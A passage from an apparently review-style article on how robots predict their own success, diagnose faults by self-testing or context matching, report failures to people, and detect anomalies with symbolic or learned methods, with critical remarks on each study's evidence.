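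They then trained a second model to judge whether the first model's prediction was correct, using the first model's confidence, the similarity of the situation to the training data and two measures of how far the task had advanced. The second model's calibration error was 2.6 points. This is not directly comparable with the first model's error, because it concerns the chance that the prediction is right, not the chance that the task succeeds. Two standard methods of correcting probabilities also greatly reduced the first model's calibration error but hardly improved its discrimination.

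Calibration is now also a concern for vision-language-action models, which are built very differently from DIARC. These neural networks turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into motor commands. Frasca and Scheutz wrote that their method could work with learned behavior if the robot also learned an explicit model of how its actions change the world. These networks do not necessarily contain such a model, so researchers have looked for a measure of confidence within the network itself.

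Zollo and Zemel (2025) describe *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* as the first study of the problem. They found that the models' confidence was miscalibrated and proposed two corrections, one of which combines a model's confidence across different wordings of the same instruction. *CalVLA* (2026) attributes the miscalibration to training models to imitate demonstrated actions, which does not teach them whether their behavior will succeed. It proposes further training on the outcomes of attempts, although it measures discrimination (how well confidence separates successes from failures) and not calibration. *VLAConf* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and calculates a calibrated chance of success from its internal features. Like Frasca and Scheutz's method, those of *CalVLA* and *VLAConf* depend on records of success and failure.

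Another recent system automates some of the work that Frasca and Scheutz left to people. In *iAm.md* (2026), an AI agent writes and revises a robot's control code using a document that describes the robot. The agent also turned failures into checks, which it kept and reused when the request changed. With the document, the agent completed the task in about 50 minutes, and 4 of 10 grasp attempts succeeded. Without it, none of 19 grasps succeeded and the agent did not finish within its 110-minute limit. These figures do not measure how accurately the robot predicted its own success.

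## Diagnosing a fault, working around it and telling people

A robot that records how its actions turn out can detect that it has lost an ability even if no sensor reports the damage. Staley and Scheutz, in *Evaluating Task-General Resilience Mechanisms in a Multi-Robot Team Task* (2021), tested this with two simulated robots that repaired failing fuel tubes on a space station. The researchers disabled one robot's repair tool and gave the robot no way to sense this. After a few repairs failed to produce the expected post-condition, a working tube, the robot inferred that it could no longer do repairs. It then switched to scanning parts of the station and reporting damaged tubes to its partner.

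In 17 trials per condition, teams with this mechanism repaired 9.35 tubes on average, compared with 7.58 for teams whose damaged robot kept trying to do repairs (p = .0027). Teams with two healthy robots always reached the trial's limit of 18, so switching roles made up at most a sixth of the loss. The scout helped only when its reports sent the working robot to a part of the station it would not otherwise have chosen.

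The damaged robot inferred what it could no longer do, but not why. The cause made no difference here because the robot could not have repaired the tool, but the cause matters when different faults need different remedies.

### Finding the cause by testing

In *Self-Debugging Robots* (2024), Thierauf and Scheutz describe a robot that looks for the cause of a fault by running tests on itself. Their main example is a Fetch robot with something covering the depth camera on its head. The camera registers obstacles in every direction, so the navigation program finds no clear path and the robot stops making progress.

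To work out the cause, the robot uses a Fault Discovery graph, a network with three kinds of node:

- **Checks** compare observations with expectations, for example whether the wheels turn as commanded or whether the camera can see the gripper.
- **Systems** are the parts and programs that each check depends on, such as the camera or the arm.
- **Faults** are conditions that would stop those systems from working, such as a broken camera or a covered one.

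The graph for the Fetch has eight checks, 16 systems and ten faults. When a check fails, the graph passes this evidence on to the systems behind the check and then to the faults that could explain the failure. A successful check is evidence that the systems behind it work. In the case of the covered camera, the robot proceeds as follows:

1. The check on navigation progress fails, although the wheel and motion sensors indicate that the robot is moving as commanded. The robot halts its plan.
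2. It raises its gripper in front of the camera and looks for a marker on it. It does not detect the marker, so either the camera or the arm could be at fault.
3. It holds the gripper in front of the laser sensor in its base. The laser detects the gripper, so the arm and the laser both work.
4. A broken camera and a covered camera would produce the same results, and no remaining test can separate them. The robot has no remedy for a broken camera, but it has one for a covered camera. It sweeps its arm past the camera, clears the obstruction and resumes its journey.

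The sweep is both a remedy and a final test, since it would have failed if the camera had been broken.

The best test to run next is one that would fail under half of the remaining faults and pass under the other half. Suppose that eight faults are equally likely and that a test would fail under k of them. On average, the test leaves (k² + (8 − k)²) / 8 candidates, which is 4 if k is 4 but 6.25 if k is 1. Three tests that each halve the list can find the fault, whereas testing for each fault in turn can take seven.

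The published algorithm does not always choose the best test. Its target is half the difference between the largest and smallest numbers of faults that any test bears on. If the available tests bear on two, four and six of eight faults, the target is (6 − 2) / 2 = 2, so the robot picks the test that bears on two faults, although the one that bears on four would narrow the list further.

Thierauf and Scheutz do not discuss the danger of the test movements. Their algorithm chooses tests for the information they provide, without considering what the arm might hit. In the example, the robot raises its arm before confirming that the arm works, and while its camera is giving false readings. DIARC's check for forbidden states could in principle rule out a dangerous test, but a robot with a covered camera may not detect that someone is within reach.

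They demonstrated the same graph on three other problems:

- **A disabled laser.** Sweeping the arm in front of the laser did not help, so the robot ignored its readings and finished the journey at a lower speed.
- **A damaged wheel and camera.** The robot ignored the camera and used its past driving data to correct its steering.
- **An emergency stop.** Every test failed because the robot could not move. It could not isolate the cause, although a power failure was the most likely, and it called for help.

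In the first two of these, Thierauf and Scheutz imitated sensor damage by covering the sensor. The robot treated the sensor as broken because its sweep had not worked. Strictly speaking, this diagnosis was wrong, but ignoring the sensor was suitable whether it was broken or covered.

The method depends on a lot of prior knowledge. The robot must already have a description of each fault and an action that remedies it. A program can learn parts of the graph from normal operation, by learning which sensor readings should agree, but Thierauf and Scheutz built most of the graph in their demonstrations by hand. They also left out intermittent faults, which could mislead the robot because it does not repeat a test once it has the result. They report no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the method can work but not how reliably.

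### Recognizing a familiar fault

The "robot apprentice" of Thierauf and colleagues diagnoses faults from the outcomes of its recent actions, without running special tests. It compares these outcomes with stored contexts, each of which is a set of success rates for one situation, and adopts the context that fits best. For example, if closing the gripper fails 2 percent of the time in normal operation and 98 percent of the time with a jammed gripper, a single failure is 49 times as likely in the jammed context as in the normal one.

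Changing context also changes the estimates for actions that the robot has not tried since the fault began. In one demonstration, the robot estimated a 0.99 probability that it could grab part of a gearbox. The researchers then jammed its gripper, and it failed to pick up a screw. Its estimate for the gearbox part fell to 0.0, while its estimate for driving up to a gear stayed at 1.0.

A context can also help the robot choose a better action. Normally the robot had a 0.83 chance of fetching a small gear and a 0.77 chance of fetching a large one, so it picked the small gear when told to pick either. The researchers then partly obstructed the gripper, which could still hold some larger objects. The robot failed to grab the caddy but succeeded with the gearbox part, which matched its context for a partial jam. When told again to pick a gear, it took the large one. If it had stopped using its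 grasping action after the first failure, it could not have picked up either gear.

The robot can only adopt a new context after its actions have begun to fail. In another demonstration, it gave a 0.96 probability of fetching the gearbox part. The researchers then cut power to its motors with the emergency stop, leaving its sensors and computers on. When asked immediately afterwards, the robot gave a probability of 1.0 for driving up to the screw, although it could not move. It then failed to move its arm and to grab the caddy. It did not give a probability of 0.0 for fetching the gearbox part until after these failures.

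The estimate therefore lags behind the fault, and a person who asks in the meantime gets a confident wrong answer. The robot compared only its three most recent actions with its contexts, an unusually small number that Thierauf and colleagues chose to keep the demonstration short. Comparing more actions would generally lengthen the lag, while comparing fewer makes it easier to mistake an ordinary failed grasp for a fault. A quick test of the motors before answering would have revealed the power cut sooner.

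The robot already had contexts for normal operation, a power failure and both kinds of jam. If a failure matches none of these, the robot can store a new context, but it then has little evidence about how the fault affects its other actions.

### What people make of a robot that admits failure

Thierauf and colleagues also tested whether people prefer a robot that reports its problems. They showed 20 people online videos of a Fetch with a jammed gripper that had been told to pick up the caddy. The participants rated their trust in each version of the robot on a seven-point scale:

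| Robot's response | Mean trust | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without comment | 2.33 | 1.32 |
| Fails and admits it | 2.73 | 1.17 |
| Fails and explains that its gripper is jammed | 3.82 | 1.41 |
| Declines beforehand, then scoops up the caddy when told to | 4.01 | 1.39 |
| Declines beforehand, offers to scoop up the caddy and does so | 4.53 | 1.61 |

People trusted each of the last three robots significantly more than either of the first two. Trust did not differ significantly among the last three or between the first two.

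The two robots with the highest ratings also got the caddy off the table, so their ratings may reflect success as much as communication. Every participant saw the silent failure first, which could have affected its rating. The fairest way to test the effect of explaining a failure is to compare the second and third robots, because both failed, both admitted it and their videos were shown in random order. Giving the reason for the failure raised mean trust by about one point.

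That explanation depended on somebody labeling the context as a jammed gripper. In one demonstration, the robot gave a less helpful explanation: "I cannot fetch the screw because grasping does not grasp."

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve puzzles with a physical robot. The robot sometimes froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grasp a piece. After a failure, it did one of three things:

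- It carried on without comment.
- It apologized, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix any problem.
- It apologized and named the problem, and if it had misplaced or dropped a piece, it also corrected the mistake.

After grasping and placement failures, people trusted the robot more if it gave either apology than if it stayed silent, but this was not the case after freezing. Trust did not differ significantly between the vague and specific apologies. In the study by Thierauf and colleagues, a bare admission of failure did not significantly raise trust. The vague apology may have worked better than that admission because it also told people what they could do, though the two experiments differed in many other ways.

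Neither study measured whether a robot's reports were reliable. Tabatabaei and colleagues programmed the failures and the responses in advance, so trust rose without the robot detecting anything. A robot that confidently gave the wrong cause might gain just as much trust until somebody acted on its explanation.

### Explicit symbols and learned detectors

Scheutz's robots diagnose faults with symbols, which are named facts, conditions and actions that a program can combine by rule. Thierauf and colleagues argue that symbols let a robot reason about a failure, plan around its effects and discuss it with people, whereas purely neural methods "struggle with these tasks". In *Self-Debugging Robots*, Thierauf and Scheutz add that their robot can find solutions in situations it has never experienced, which they say trained policies (learned programs that choose a robot's movements) typically cannot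 do.

Learned methods can, however, help a robot recover without identifying the fault. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) trained a detector mainly on camera images from normal runs. A neural network turns each new image into a list of numbers, and the detector raises an alarm if that list is too far from every stored example. The robot then pauses for a few seconds. If the alarm persists, it moves its arm slightly, then restarts from a position similar to ones that led to success before.

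They first tested this on a robot arm reaching for a door handle while people blocked its view or otherwise disturbed it. The arm succeeded in none of 20 trials without the method and in 75 percent with it. In a second task, placing an object in a bowl, success rose from 48 to 60 percent, a difference of three successes in 25 trials, which could easily be chance.

This approach does not require a list of possible faults, but the detector missed about 18 percent of abnormal images in a separate test, and about 26 percent of its alarms were false. It also missed some collisions with the door handle, which caused most of the remaining failures in the first task. Because the detector does not identify causes, the robot cannot tell a person what to fix. In the bowl task, the researchers removed each disturbance after five to eight seconds, but pausing or restarting would not help a robot with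 a lasting problem, such as tape over its camera.

Newer systems do try to identify causes. *RoboBRIDGE* (2026) describes a robot that regularly runs a quick check for success, for example with a vision-language model (a neural network trained on images and text). If the check detects a failure with enough confidence, the robot stops, and a second model infers the cause and chooses a recovery. The review *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes several datasets for training such models. One of them, AHA, consists of successful demonstrations that researchers altered to create failures, so that a model could learn to explain failures in words.

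These systems weaken the claim that neural methods struggle to reason about failures and discuss them, but they still make mistakes. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia Pinel and colleagues (2026) show their vision-language model judging a failed grasp successful. Running such a model continuously also takes a lot of computation, so *RAFAIL* (2026) uses one only in advance, to label successful demonstrations for a detector that then works without it. Learned detectors can also detect a fault late. Sentinel, presented in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), looks for erratic movements and lack of progress, but detects failures only as they occur.

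The stronger argument for symbols is that a person can inspect the diagnosis. In a Fault Discovery graph, an engineer can find the check that failed and correct a missing link. A vision-language model can give a fluent reason for its answer, but that reason may itself be wrong. A diagnosis that can be inspected can still be wrong too, as the covered laser showed. Without success rates for the Fault Discovery graph, nobody can say whether it identifies causes more accurately than the learned systems.

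### Learning to deal with unforeseen changes

Scheutz's group has added learning to its symbolic systems. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (2024), tested a software agent that had to craft a pogo stick in a world similar to the game Minecraft. The world could change without warning, for example when new objects appeared or other characters behaved differently. When its predictions fail, the agent assumes its knowledge is incomplete and may experiment to improve it. If reasoning and exploration do not solve the problem, another component can learn a new behavior by trial and error.

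A separate evaluation team tested the agent on 288 changes, many of which the team had hidden from the developers. The purely symbolic version detected the change correctly in 83.3 percent of test series and achieved its goal in 64.4 percent of attempts. Adding trial-and-error learning raised these figures slightly, to 84.7 and 66.6 percent. A version that also learned to predict other characters' behavior detected more changes, 88.7 percent, but achieved its goal less often, 61.9 percent. Goel and colleagues ran each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

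Learning helped more in four scenarios that Goel and colleagues designed so that the symbolic methods would not be enough. Success rose from 0 to 59 percent in one scenario but only from 5 to 10 percent in another. In the main test, a detector that used only images did much worse than the symbolic agent, with 56.6 percent correct detections and a false-positive rate of 34.1 percent. But the simulation gave the symbolic agent descriptions of its surroundings, which a physical robot would have to derive from its sensors.

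In *Robots that Learn to Solve Symbolic Novelties with Self-Generated RL Simulations*, Thierauf and Scheutz (2025) applied a related idea to a physical robot. They acknowledge that symbolic systems "struggle to handle novelty" because such systems work from a fixed set of facts. Their robot arm had to move toy food from a cabinet to a pot but had no action for opening the cabinet.

The robot used a vision-language model to identify the objects in view and their positions. From these it built several rough simulations, each assuming a different way the cabinet might open. It practiced in a simulation and then tried the solution on the real cabinet. It first tried to turn the handle. The effort measured at its wrist showed that this had failed, so it discarded the simulations in which the handle turned. It then pulled the handle, opened the door and moved the food to the pot.

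As in the Fault Discovery graph, a failed action eliminates possible explanations, but here the robot also acquires a new action. It still needs 3D models of basic parts such as doors and drawers, and a person had to tell it that the food was in the cabinet. Thierauf and Scheutz also made the robot choose the wrong action first. They report a single demonstration and argue that repeated trials would be inappropriate because the system is deterministic. This argument is unconvincing because their algorithm chooses among the simulations at random and a physical grasp can vary between attempts.
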